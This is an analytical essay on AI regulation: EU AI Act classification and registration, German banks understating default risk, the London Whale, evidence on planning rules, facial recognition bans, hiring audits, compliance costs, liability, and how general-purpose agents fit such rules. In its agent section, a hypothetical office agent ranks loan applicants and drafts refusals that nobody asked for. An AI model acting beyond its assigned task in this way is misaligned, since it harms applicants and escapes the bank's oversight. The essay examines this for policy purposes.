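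Lawmakers cut the information providers have to enter in the public database. EDRi's April 2026 open letter, *Safeguard the AI Act*, complained that the versions favoured by Parliament and the Council both left out the countries where a system is on sale and the provider's reason for exempting itself. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* objects that the final deal also puts less information in the database, making it harder for outsiders to judge whether a provider classified its system correctly.

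Even a short entry is useful because a journalist or competitor could compare a company's claim to be exempt with the promises on its website. Competitors may be the most eager readers of the database, especially if they paid for full compliance and are losing sales as a result. An authority can then ask for the full assessment, order the provider to comply, and fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

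But the duty to register applies only to a provider that accepts that its system has a listed use and then claims an exemption. The company that calls its loan scorer budget software says the product has no listed use, so it registers nothing. Registration therefore puts pressure on the more candid company, and a provider that wants to avoid attention has a reason to relabel its product rather than claim an exemption.

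Nobody knows how many providers will try either route, because the high-risk rules don't apply yet. Some American agencies downgraded their AI uses by saying that the output was not the "principal basis" for a decision, which suggests that a fair number of providers will try.

### How German banks reported too little risk

A rule that requires a process leaves the firm itself to produce the result. The best evidence that firms take advantage of this comes from *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022), a study of German banks. From 2007, banks could use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed. The ECB later spent years identifying faults in this system.

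Under this system, the capital requirement for a business loan depends partly on the bank's estimate of the borrower's chance of defaulting within a year. The older, simpler system set a fixed requirement for ordinary unsecured business loans, so the bank's estimate made no difference.

Of the 1,603 banks in the sample, 45 applied to use their own models. Behn and colleagues explain that these banks had to move nearly all their loans to the new system, typically within five years, but could move a portfolio only after supervisors had approved its model. Supervisors couldn't examine every model at once, and they held back those with too little data or poor results. For several years, a bank therefore had loans under both systems and reported default estimates for both, but the estimates affected its capital only in the approved portfolios.

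These are the results for the 45 banks from 2008 to 2012:

| | Approved portfolios | Portfolios awaiting approval |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated probability of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

In the approved portfolios, the estimates were too low in all five years. Behn and colleagues put the gap at 0.5 to 1 percentage point in an earlier version of the study, from 2016, which means five to ten more defaults per 1,000 loans than the models predicted.

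The interest rates are the hardest figures for the banks to explain, because they charged more for the loans they reported as safer. This suggests they knew about the risk and priced it in. This evidence is a little less direct than the rest, because the researchers had to work out the rates from other records, for a smaller sample of loans.

### Why the staggered approval matters

Averages alone don't prove that the capital rules caused the low estimates, because the recession might have hit some companies in the approved portfolios unexpectedly hard. The researchers therefore looked at firms that borrowed from at least two banks at the same time.

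Suppose a toolmaker borrows from Bank A, where its loan is in an approved portfolio, and from Bank B, where the portfolio is still awaiting approval. Both banks estimate the chance that the toolmaker will default in the next year. German loan contracts commonly treat a default on one loan as a default on all of them, so the two banks are predicting the same event. If Bank A's estimate is lower, the toolmaker's finances and the recession can't explain the difference, because they are the same for both banks.

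Across such firms, banks' risk estimates were 22 to 29 per cent lower when they determined how much capital the bank had to hold. If Bank B put the toolmaker's risk at 0.38 per cent, the median estimate, Bank A would typically put it at 0.27 to 0.30 per cent. The lower estimates reduced the capital requirement by 12.5 to 17.5 per cent.

The gap remained when the researchers also allowed for differences between banks in each year, such as Bank A possibly being more optimistic than others. They could do this because each bank had loans in both groups.

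The main weakness of the design is that the order of approval was not random. Supervisors generally approved the better models first, and these models did distinguish better between borrowers who would default and those who wouldn't. But a better model should also come closer to the true default rate, so this order should have made the gap smaller. Banks could still have first put forward models that happened to be too optimistic, which would also make capital too low, but for a different reason.

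The researchers dealt with the order of approval by running further tests that compared only approved loans with one another. They expected more underreporting where a bank had more to gain, and found it in three places:

- Banks that were short of capital reported lower risk for the same firm in the same year than banks with plenty.
- So did banks for which loans made up a large part of the balance sheet.
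- The underreporting was greatest for firms with a low risk of default, where a small cut in the estimate saves the most capital.

Bad luck or poor data would not easily produce this pattern. The problem was also worse at banks that estimated more of the inputs themselves, such as how much they would lose if a borrower defaulted. It was smaller for borrowing firms with a credit rating from an outside agency, possibly because supervisors could compare the bank's estimate with the rating. That finding is tentative because only 0.1 per cent of the borrowing firms had a rating.

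Behn and colleagues found that banks' estimates for loans made in the year after the reform understated defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more in 2009, and 1 point more in 2010, than their estimates for loans made the year before. They don't accuse the banks of outright fraud. Estimates for existing loans didn't change significantly when the loans moved to the new system, so banks do not seem to have gone through their books lowering the numbers. The researchers compare the underestimation on new loans to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being reliable once people have a reason to influence it. For example, a banker who hears that a customer's manager is about to leave has less reason to record it if doing so raises the bank's capital requirement.

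By the researchers' rough calculation, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76 per cent, if actual default rates had replaced the estimates. In a summary for the Cato Institute, they argue that simpler and more transparent rules would work better. The study doesn't settle that question, because they don't weigh the underreporting against the benefits of the new system. The older rules were also known to let banks earn more by choosing the riskiest loans in each category, since all loans in a category required the same capital.

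### The London Whale

In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost $6.2 billion on the "London Whale" trades made by its chief investment office. SR 11-7, the American guidance on model risk, had been in force since April 2011, and the loss shows how a bank can put a model through review and end up with a worse one.

The office traded credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies pay their debts. According to the trade press article *JP Morgan manipulated VAR and CRM models at London whale unit*, the office was trying to reduce its risk-weighted assets and therefore the capital the bank needed.

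The bank limited the office's trading partly through a measure called value at risk. If a portfolio's value at risk is $100 million at the 95 per cent level, the model predicts that the portfolio will lose less than that on 19 days out of 20. Traders who reach their limit have to reduce their positions, persuade someone to raise the limit or find a model that gives a lower figure.

In January 2012 the office was over its risk limit. At the end of that month, the bank approved a new model for measuring the office's risk, and the measured risk fell by about half overnight, although the office's positions were as large as before.

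JPMorgan's own investigation later found that the reviewers had come under pressure to work quickly and may have been more willing to overlook the model's flaws as a result. The model ran on a set of spreadsheets, and staff copied data from one to another by hand. One formula should have divided the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. For a rate that rose from 100 to 110, the two calculations are

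intended: 10 ÷ 105 = 9.5 per cent

actual: 10 ÷ 210 = 4.8 per cent.

The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so the formula halved every measured change. This made the market look calmer and lowered the value at risk.

The formula may have been an honest mistake. But if it had doubled the measured risk instead of reducing it, the traders would have complained at once and somebody would have found the error. The 2011 guidance had warned that a model's users tend to report only the errors that hurt them.

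Other measures gave the bank plenty of warning. In February 2012, one risk gauge projected a possible loss of $6.3 billion, according to ABI's *Senate Panel Says JPMorgan Misled Regulators and Investors*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. A key risk manager dismissed it as "garbage". *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, a summary of the official findings by the investor site Insider Monkey, reports that by 17 April the office had been over another of its limits for 71 days, by 1,074 per cent. The bank withdrew the new model in May, after the trades had become a scandal.

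The main official account is the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). The Los Angeles Times (2013) reports that the subcommittee concluded the bank had tried to hide the losses from regulators and the public, and that the OCC had failed to discover the trades and investigate them properly.

JPMorgan had model reviewers, an approval procedure and risk limits, as the guidance recommended. But the reviewers lacked the influence the guidance meant by "effective challenge", and couldn't keep a flawed model out of use when a powerful office wanted it. This single case became famous because it went so badly, so it can't show how often banks rush a model through approval. The London Whale shows how a distorted result can come about, but the German study is much better evidence of how common such results are.

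### What an outsider can detect

A firm can avoid an application-based rule by changing how it describes a system's use, which leaves the law covering fewer systems than it should. If a firm games a process-based rule, the law still covers its system, but the figures it reports are wrong. Outsiders can look for changed descriptions by checking which products are missing from the high-risk tier, but to find wrong figures they have to compare what firms reported with what happened later.

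Changes to a product's description are usually easier to notice, because the product is on sale and anyone can compare its brochure with the law or with a competitor's product registered as high-risk. OQ brought the SCHUFA case with little more than a refused loan and a score. Proving that the description is wrong is harder, since that depends on legal argument and on how customers use the product. Outsiders are also unlikely to notice a tool that a firm built for its own use and never advertised.

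Manipulated figures are harder to notice because the paperwork looks complete. A bank that expects 180 defaults and gets 280 can plausibly blame a bad year, as in the back-testing example. Behn and colleagues could rule out that excuse because they had the German central bank's records of what different banks had predicted for the same borrowers. Data like that supports a stronger case than most legal arguments about what a product is for.

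An AI regulator could have several independent teams test the same system, then compare their results with the developer's. The regulator would have to choose the teams itself, because a developer could pick lenient ones.

The German banks' behaviour may not carry over to AI, however, because they had an unusually direct reason to report low risk: a slightly lower estimate saved a little capital on each of thousands of loans. Most process duties for AI don't reward small changes in a reported figure. Under the AI Act, a provider whose loan scorer has an error rate of 6 per cent pays no more than one whose scorer has a rate of 5 per cent. A provider has a strong reason to understate its error rate only if the true rate would keep the product off the market. Gaming would then be concentrated among systems that are close to failing the requirements, and honest reporting could be common elsewhere.

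Developers of the most capable models may have more to gain from understating risk than the banks did. If a test shows that a model is dangerous, the developer may have to delay a release worth a great deal of money, and the developer often runs the test itself. Its risk estimates are also much harder to check afterwards, because catastrophes are rare, whereas some borrowers default every year. Suppose a developer puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1 per cent a year and the true figure is 0.2 per cent. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is 99.5 per cent if the developer is right and 99.0 per cent if it is wrong, so a regulator could learn almost nothing from five such years about whether the developer had reported half the true risk.

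## Whether the rules reduce harm, and what they cost

A firm can classify its systems correctly, follow every required step and report honest figures, and still harm as many people as before. Nobody can yet measure whether the EU's high-risk requirements prevent harm, because they don't apply until December 2027. But researchers have measured the effects of rules that require firms to plan in older industries. Coglianese and Crum cite two of these studies, one about toxic chemicals and one about food safety, when they argue that such rules can work for AI.

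### Toxic chemicals

In the 1990s, 14 American states made manufacturing plants review how they used toxic chemicals and set goals and procedures for reducing the risk. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used records from just over 31,000 plants to compare changes in toxic releases at plants with and without such laws, because releases might have been falling everywhere. Plants under the laws cut their releases by more and were more likely to change their production so that it created less toxic waste.

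*Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* (2020), an overview of regulators' options, puts the reduction Bennear found at 30 per cent. A plant that would have released 80 tonnes in a year without the law would have released about 56 with it. But the difference between the two groups disappeared by the time the laws were six years old.

Perhaps plants made the cheapest reductions first and then treated the plan as paperwork. An explanation more favorable to the laws is that plants in other states copied what the first group had learned, which would close the gap even though everyone was still polluting less. Bui and Kapon (2011), in *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, found that knowledge about preventing pollution spread between states, mainly among plants in the same industry.

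Bui and Kapon studied nearly 6,500 plants from 1988 to 2003 and estimated that state programmes such as telephone hotlines, seminars and grants cut a plant's releases by 11 to 15 per cent. If the states with planning laws also offered more help of this kind, that help could account for some of the 30 per cent reduction that Bennear estimated.

The Clean Air Act could also account for some of the apparent effect of planning. The chemicals it regulates make up about half of all reported toxic releases by weight, so if the Act happened to reduce releases more in the 14 states, the difference would be wrongly attributed to planning. Those chemicals are hard to exclude because the official database marked only two of the federal government's 17 priority chemicals as covered by the Act, while Bui and Kapon found that it covered all 17.

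Plants also report their own releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* points out that closer monitoring could raise or lower the reported figures, depending on whether regulators can check them. And a total in pounds treats all chemicals alike, so a plant that replaced a large amount of a mildly toxic chemical with a small amount of a very toxic one would seem to have improved.

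Planning probably reduced pollution for a few years, though perhaps by less than 30 per cent. The laws were also cheaper to obey than the AI Act, since a planning law need not require firms to carry out their plans.

### Juice, eggs and workplace accidents

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires juice makers to write safety plans like those of the meat plants, under a system called HACCP. The rule took effect between 2002 and 2004, depending on the size of the business. *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration’s Final Juice HACCP* (Minor and Parrett, 2017) estimated the rule's effect from reports of illness between 1998 and 2008.

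Minor and Parrett used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group under the rule. For example, if illnesses from juice fell by 600 a year but, judging by the comparison group, would have fallen by 100 anyway, the estimated effect of the rule would be 500 fewer illnesses a year. Their actual estimate was 462 to 508 fewer illnesses a year, and they concluded that the benefits compared favourably with the cost.

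The plans can't take all the credit, because the FDA also set a fixed target. Its proposal in the Federal Register (1998) required juice makers to reduce germs by a factor of 100,000, and University of Florida IFAS lists the same target in the final rule. A bottle that started with 1,000 germs would then have an expected

1,000 ÷ 100,000 = 0.01 germs,

or one surviving germ in every hundred bottles. Heating the juice achieves this, and almost all producers already did so. According to FoodReview, only about 2 per cent of American juice was unpasteurised in the late 1990s, and from 1998 untreated juice had to carry a warning label. Some of the fall in illness may have come from the label, or from producers who simply bought a pasteuriser.

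The estimate also depends on very few outbreaks. *Juice-Associated Outbreaks of Human Illness in the United States, 1995 through 2005* counts 21 in those 11 years. One more or one fewer large outbreak could change the estimate considerably.

The evidence on egg safety rules is less encouraging. In 2009 the FDA predicted that new rules for egg farms would prevent about 79,000 illnesses a year from one type of salmonella, a fall of 37 per cent. Lutter (2015), in *How Effective Are Federal Food Safety Regulations?*, compared that type with other types of salmonella, which the rules did not target. The data ruled out an effect as large as the FDA predicted and were consistent with no effect. Lutter thinks the benefits may have been smaller than the FDA's original estimate of the costs.

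Minor and Parrett (2016), in *A retrospective review of the economic impact*, found 308 to 434 fewer egg-related illnesses a year, but they studied the proposed rule, using data that ended in 2008. A proposal doesn't oblige farmers to do anything, so either farmers acted early or something else was already making eggs safer. The study's figure is not directly comparable with the FDA's, which included an estimate of cases that no laboratory confirmed. The egg rule also required farmers to adopt particular control measures, so it is a weaker test of planning than the pollution laws.

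The research organisation RAND studied a California rule that requires employers to run a programme for preventing workplace injuries. Medical Xpress (2012) reports that RAND found no evidence that the state's rate of workplace deaths fell after the rule came in, although it concluded that the programme can reduce injuries. Workplace deaths are rare and have many causes, so a modest benefit would be hard to see in statewide figures.

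Bennear reviewed the research on flexible rules of all kinds in *Flexible Environmental Regulation* and concluded that many of them "can sometimes work, to some degree". That conclusion seems about right for required planning.

### Whether AI resembles juice

Juice is close to an ideal case. Health officials count the people who fall ill, the cause is a germ, heat kills the germ, and an inspector can test a bottle. The loan scorer does worse on every point:

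| | Juice | Loan scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone measure the harm? | Yes, at least in outbreaks | Defaults, yes; wrongful refusals, mostly not |
| Is the cause known? | Yes | It could be the data, the design or how staff use the score |
| Does the firm have a reason to act on its plan? | Yes, because the target is binding and an outbreak drives customers away | Yes for defaults, less so for refusals |
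| Can an inspector judge the result? | Yes, with a laboratory test | Only with the bank's data and a good deal of skill |

Coglianese and Crum accept that outside regulators often can't monitor the harms from AI, and treat this as a reason to require processes. But a regulator who can't observe the harm also can't tell whether a firm's plan reduced it.

Incentives also differ. Firms have told researchers that pollution planning helped them find cost-effective improvements, presumably in part because a plant that wastes fewer chemicals has to buy fewer. A bank also saves money when a plan reduces defaults. It loses money whenever it refuses someone who would have repaid, but that loss never appears in its accounts, so nobody's bonus depends on avoiding it. A plan may achieve very little when a firm benefits from the problem the plan is meant to fix, as the German banks did when their low default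 estimates reduced the capital they had to hold.

Bui and Kapon's results suggest that inspection matters too. Plants responded to filing fees and to penalties for not reporting, but only by changing their releases of chemicals that regulators could easily monitor.

Rules that leave choices to firms can fail when regulators lack the knowledge to judge those choices, as happened in New Zealand. The country replaced detailed building standards with rules that set the result and let builders choose the method. Builders tried new, cheaper materials, and neither they nor the inspectors had enough experience to know whether the materials would keep water out. The materials let water in, and several thousand homes and apartment buildings were later at risk of collapse. These rules were performance-based, but an inspector reading a company's plan for a new kind of AI system would have much the same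 problem.

Regulators could make some AI harms easier to measure. For example, they might require the bank to lend to a small random sample of the applicants its scorer narrowly rejects. If the scorer predicts that 10 per cent of these people will default and only 4 per cent do, the bank and its supervisor can see how much the scorer overestimated the risk, and that it has been rejecting people it should have accepted. The bank would lose some money on the experiment, but a planning rule backed by such a measurement would resemble the juice rule much more closely.

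### Bans on police facial recognition

Several American cities and states have banned their police from using facial recognition, which lets researchers compare crime before and after. Kim and Joo (2025), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement*, found that police cleared significantly fewer crimes after a full ban, and that the decline was uniform across races and genders. *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2025) examines the effects of adopting the technology, using 268 cities that did so at different times between 1997 and 2020 or not at all. It links adoption to lower rates of homicide and other serious violence, but not to greater racial disparities in arrests for violent crime.

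Both studies are evidence against bans, but they measure the drawbacks of a ban and not the surveillance and false arrests that its supporters want to prevent. American police generally count a crime as cleared once they have arrested and charged someone and referred the case for prosecution, so a false match that leads to the wrong person's arrest can raise the clearance rate.

There are other reasons for caution about the clearance result. San Francisco's ban dates from 2019 and many others followed soon after, so the pandemic and the protests of 2020 disrupted policing at about the same time. Police may also use the technology too rarely for a ban to make much difference to a whole city. Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* reports that Detroit's police, who may use it only for violent crimes and home invasions, ran nine searches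 in one year and got one lead. (All nine were searches for Black men, so tighter rules had not removed the worry about race.)

Police can also get around some of the bans by asking other agencies to run searches for them. San Francisco police asked for at least five searches, none successful, and Austin police made 13 such requests to a neighbouring force, according to Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others*. A complete ban might therefore have a larger effect, good or bad, than researchers measured.

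No study seems to have tested whether banning police use of facial recognition reduces false arrests. Fortune's *Police continue to use facial recognition software despite evidence of racial bias* (2025) reports that few police departments keep records of when they use the technology, which would make such a study difficult. Legislators in Virginia and New Orleans have already reversed their bans without the most relevant figure, the bans' effect on false arrests.

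### Use tiers and hiring audits

Evidence on use tiers is even thinner. Outside AI, American fuel economy rules are a rough parallel because they set one target for cars and a lower one for light trucks. Carmakers redesigned large cars to count as light trucks, and SUV sales grew enormously. The rules improved fuel economy at first, but the boundary between the tiers also encouraged people to drive bigger vehicles. The boundary of the AI Act's high-risk tier could similarly distort product design.

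Nobody appears to have compared who gets jobs in New York before and after Local Law 144, the city's hiring audit law. *Auditing Work* (2024) concludes from interviews with 16 experts and practitioners that the law failed to create an effective system of audits, which makes a large effect on hiring unlikely. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that the law had led some employers to avoid the tools altogether, even though the city was not enforcing it. This helped applicants only if the recruiters who read their applications instead were fairer than the software.

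An improvement in published impact ratios wouldn't settle whether the rules reduce harm. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that an auditor can construct the test data in several ways, which may give very different results. An employer's ratio could rise from 0.75 to 0.85 because its new auditor constructed the data differently.

An audit in Barcelona shows two further problems. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, examined five years of records from the city's employment agency, whose staff search a commercial platform for candidates and draw up shortlists for employers. The records cover about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy. (Galdón-Clavell runs a company that carries out such audits, and so has an interest in showing that simpler ones fall short.)

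Overall, men and women did equally well. But for jobs in the middle of the salary range, women reached the shortlist at 0.79 times the rate of men, just below the four-fifths mark. For women aged 46 to 55, the ratio was 0.77. Candidates aged 55 and over did not appear in the records, although they make up 15.6 per cent of the city's labour force. New York's audits cover sex, race and ethnicity but not age, and a single ratio for men and women would not have revealed the lower ratios in these groups.

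The gap in shortlisting between men and women also shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. If Barcelona had introduced yearly bias audits in 2018, officials could easily have credited them with the whole improvement. Finding out whether audits work will require a comparison group, as Bennear had.

### What compliance costs and who pays

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that a provider would spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements for an average high-risk system, worth about €170,000, and another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification. That comes to

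€6,000 + €3,000 = €9,000 at the low end, and

€7,000 + €7,500 = €14,500 at the high end,

or 5 to 9 per cent of the system's value. The Commission expected deployers to spend a further €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

The appliedAI Institute for Europe cites an estimate of €216,000 to €319,000 for a firm with 50 employees, which is at least 14 times as high. Much of the gap probably comes from the quality management system, which a medical device maker already has and a software startup must build from scratch. Both figures predate the final Act, and nobody can yet check them against actual costs.

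Suppose the higher figure is right and the provider sells its loan scorer to 30 banks, each of which assesses 10,000 applicants a year. The first-year cost per bank is

€216,000 ÷ 30 = €7,200 to €319,000 ÷ 30 = €10,633,

which works out at roughly €1 per applicant. The banks could pass this on to borrowers, who would hardly notice. If a bank builds a scorer for itself at the same compliance cost, it pays €22 to €32 per applicant. A startup with one customer has nobody to share the cost with, which supports Perault's complaint about startups.

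Whether the money is well spent depends on how many wrongful refusals it prevents. If each one costs an applicant €2,000, perhaps through borrowing elsewhere at a higher rate, the provider's first-year spending pays for itself once it prevents 108 to 160 of them. With 300,000 applicants, that is about one in every 2,000. The requirements could plausibly achieve this, but without a way to count wrongful refusals, neither supporters nor critics can show whether they do.

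Banks rarely publish what they spend on validating models, so only a rough calculation is possible. Suppose a validator costs $200,000 a year, including overheads, and can validate five models in that time. Each validation then costs $40,000. A bank that validates all of its 300 models every three years spends

100 × $40,000 = $4 million a year.

If it follows the 2026 guidance and fully validates only its 60 most important models, it spends $800,000. It saves a large amount because it checks the other 240 models less thoroughly.

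Validation can pay for itself. In the back-testing example, 100 more borrowers defaulted than the scorer had predicted. If the bank lost $5,000 on each, the $500,000 would have paid for a dozen validations. The bank's shareholders pay for both validation and defaults, so they have good reason to spend the right amount on validation, at least for predicting defaults.

### Liability instead of prior rules

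Because the benefits of imposing rules before harm occurs are so uncertain, some writers would rely on the law after harm has occurred, as Perault would. Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) argue in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* for making liability the main way to regulate AI.

Kretschmer and colleagues object to two requirements in the draft AI Act. The first was that training data be complete and free of errors, which nobody can confirm without already knowing the truth. Data also go out of date, so a credit-scoring model trained on loans made before a recession may be wrong afterwards, even if its data were once good. Legislators later softened this requirement. The second was human oversight. People can't check every output of a large system, will probably miss rare errors if they check only a sample, and may react too slowly to prevent the harm. Kretschmer and colleagues think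 oversight helps only with errors that follow a pattern, and only if somebody spots the pattern.

Under liability rules, the firm decides how much care to take. It would have to remedy any breach of the law, so it would need to know what data went into its system and how to retrain it. Kretschmer and colleagues would divide responsibility between developers and deployers according to where the harm originates and how often the system is used.

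The economic logic is attractive. Suppose a lender's scorer has a 10 per cent chance of causing €1 million of harm, and €50,000 of extra testing would prevent it. If the lender has to pay for all the harm, its expected bill is

0.10 × €1,000,000 = €100,000,

so it pays for the testing. No regulator has to know anything about scorers. But if only one in five victims finds out what happened and can prove it, the expected bill falls to €20,000, and the lender does better to skip the testing and pay the occasional claim.

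*What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) examined what happened after 1,060 AI incidents in a public database. In 51 per cent, the organisation responsible made at least some kind of statement. Only 15 per cent led to any remedy, 6 per cent of the reports mentioned compensation, and in 4 per cent the product or feature was withdrawn.

These figures have weaknesses. The database draws mostly on news reports, which seldom mention private settlements, so the true share with compensation is probably higher. A language model did most of the sorting, and it agreed with human coders on the type of action 87 per cent of the time. Some of the incidents may have caused no loss that a court would compensate. On the other hand, the database includes only cases that had already come to public attention, so it would miss someone whose loan application was quietly rejected by a biased scoring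 system.

Legislators can make claims easier to prove. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability law in 2022 that would have helped claimants get evidence, but abandoned it in 2025.

Damages may also come too late to repair the harm. No payment can bring back the woman whom the self-driving car killed in Arizona, and money only partly makes up for months in jail after a false match. Courts still routinely award damages for such harms, and the prospect of paying them makes companies more careful. It has less effect on a company that couldn't pay the full amount. A developer with $500 million in assets can lose no more than that, whether its model causes $1 billion of damage or $100 billion, so it has no extra financial reason to prevent the larger loss.

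Gas drilling raises the same problem, because a driller may have gone out of business by the time anyone finds polluted groundwater. The US government therefore makes companies that drill on federal land post a bond, which they lose if they don't clean up. A legislature could ask AI developers for something similar. *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* notes that bonds tie up money, which can keep small firms out of an industry, and that governments tend to set them too low. A driller could cover all its federal leases in the country with a bond of $150,000, an amount that had not changed in over 50 years.

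Liability would also need some of the process rules it is supposed to replace. An applicant who sues over a biased loan score needs to know what data the scorer used and how it calculated the score. If the law doesn't require lenders to record this information, a careless lender may not have the evidence that a court could use against a careful one.

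## Whether either kind of rule fits general-purpose models and agents

A careful lender can show a court what its loan scorer was for, which data it used and how it calculated a score. The lender would struggle to show any of this if it used a general-purpose agent instead. The EU AI Act and American bank guidance both assume that somebody can state a system's purpose in advance, so that a provider can classify the system or a validator can test it.

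Suppose the bank buys an office agent, built on a large language model, to handle correspondence. The agent can read files, search the web, fill in forms and write emails, and it chooses which of these to do and in what order. Someone gives it access to the folder of loan applications, and a loan officer asks it to clear a backlog of 300. It opens each file, judges from the bank statements who will probably repay, moves the most promising applications to the top and drafts refusals for the rest. The agent has done the job of a credit scorer, although nobody at the bank or the software company set out to build one.

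### Who is responsible under Article 25

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company takes over the original provider's high-risk duties if it:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards
- changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk

The European Commission confirms in its draft classification guidelines that the last case includes general-purpose systems. A bank that uses its office agent for credit scoring can therefore become the provider. The software company must then give the bank the information, technical access and help it needs to comply, unless the company clearly specified that customers must not turn the product into a high-risk system.

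A company that sells agents therefore has good reason to rule out lending. Under the draft, though, the exclusion works only if the company's sales pitch, examples and manual all agree with it. The result for the bank depends on how the company describes its product:

| How the company presents the agent | Who is the provider once the agent assesses applicants | What the bank can demand |
|---|---|---|
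| Useful for any office work, with no excluded uses | The software company | The instructions due to any deployer of a high-risk system |
| Terms of service exclude lending, but the brochure shows a lender using it | The software company | The same |
| For correspondence only, with no mention of lending | The bank | Information and help under Article 25 |
| Lending clearly excluded in every document | The bank | Nothing under Article 25 |

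The first row is more demanding for software companies than it looks. An agent that can read a loan file can also read job applications, exam papers and asylum claims, all of which fall within fields listed in Annex III. The Commission would treat such uses as part of the agent's purpose, in particular where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A company that excluded none of these uses might have to meet the high-risk requirements for several fields, so a sensible company will exclude all Annex III uses in everything it publishes.

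That moves the duties to the bank, which knows much less about how the agent works and has no right under Article 25 to the documents it needs. The bank can still ask for them in the contract, which might work for a large bank but probably wouldn't for a small one.

The bank may also dispute that it changed the agent's purpose. If managers adopt the loan officer's method for the whole department, the bank has clearly changed it. If one officer tried the method once, against the bank's policy, a lawyer could call it misuse. The Commission distinguishes a system's intended purpose from its "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which by definition falls outside that purpose. On this argument, neither company was the provider of a high-risk system that morning, even though software assessed 300 people's credit. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could usefully cover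 improvisation by employees.

### How the Act classifies an agent that chooses its own steps

The Act's definition of an AI system covers systems with "varying levels of autonomy", so it includes agents. The Commission's draft chapter on the general principles of classification doesn't mention agents.

Classification depends on the use the provider intended, not on what the agent decides to do. An agent sold for credit assessment is high-risk even when it is only filing letters. Classification is harder when an agent starts ranking applicants by their finances to clear a backlog, although the provider excluded lending and the officer using it never asked for a ranking. On a literal reading, nobody intended the high-risk use. The EU's Court of Justice might well reject that reading, as it rejected SCHUFA's argument that a credit score was not a decision, but no court has considered the question.

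The exemption in Article 6(3) also fits agents badly. A tool that only copies figures from payslips into a form can qualify for it. An agent given that task might also comment that an applicant's income looks unreliable, which is profiling and rules out the exemption. The provider could safely rely on the exemption only if the software prevented the agent from doing anything but copying.

A bank can avoid most of these puzzles by classifying an agent by what it can access and influence. If the agent can open applicants' files and its output can influence a loan, the bank treats it as high-risk, whatever its task. Some harmless work is then treated as high-risk, but the classification doesn't change from one request to the next.

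Complying would still be hard. The bank can easily log every file the agent opens, and it can arrange human oversight. But it can't check whether the language model's training data represent self-employed borrowers, and it would have to decide what "appropriate" accuracy means for a system that writes memos.

Supporters of rules on uses can fairly reply that an applicant who loses a loan is in the same position whether a scorer or an agent assessed the file, and that the Act is meant to protect the applicant in both cases. Its drafters could list creditworthiness assessment without foreseeing office agents. If the bank cannot document how the agent judges applicants, it can keep the agent out of the loan folder and go on using its scorer. That would be a reasonable result. But the reply depends on somebody at the bank noticing what the agent is doing, which is easy to miss when the bank never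 bought a credit product.

### What American bank regulators left out

American regulators avoided the problem in April 2026 by excluding generative and agentic AI from SR 26-2, their guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve explains in a footnote that these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". As a result, the guidance can cover only part of a process. If the office agent sends applicants' details to the bank's old scorer and writes up the results, the guidance applies to the scorer but not to the agent that chose what to send.

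American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that bankers must work out the risks of agents for themselves. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, also in American Banker, replies that the agencies left these tools out because they change too fast for a fixed framework, and not necessarily because banks may leave them ungoverned. The reply is right about the law, since a bank that lends through an agent must still obey lending law and regulators can still act against unsafe practices. But banks face the same rapid change and have to decide on controls anyway.

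The agencies said in April that they would "in the near future" publish a request for information on model risk, particularly AI. FINOS's *SR 11-7 Just Wrote Itself Out of the GenAI Conversation* (2026) therefore describes the exclusion as a chance for banks to influence the eventual rules. FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models* also reports the plan. No federal request seems to have appeared by early December.

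New York's financial regulator is asking financial firms and AI developers about agents that deal with consumers, according to Insurance Journal's *New York Regulator Wants to Know How AI Is Being Used* (2026). Its questions cover what the agents may do, what data they use and how firms control them. The answers will inform future policy.

Bank examiners haven't waited for new guidance to ask about AI. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported in June that regulators had begun raising it in routine examinations. By October, the Federal Reserve and two other US regulators were asking whether banks could control increasingly autonomous systems, according to unnamed sources cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026)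 reports that state agencies supervise about 79 per cent of American banks and that their umbrella group has published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use. State attorneys general want Congress to go further, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026).

### The OCC's framework for examiners

The fullest federal text on banks' agents is the framework that the OCC (2026) published in November. It refers to AI as "Super Intelligence", following an executive order, but means the same technologies. (The OCC used AI to help write it.)

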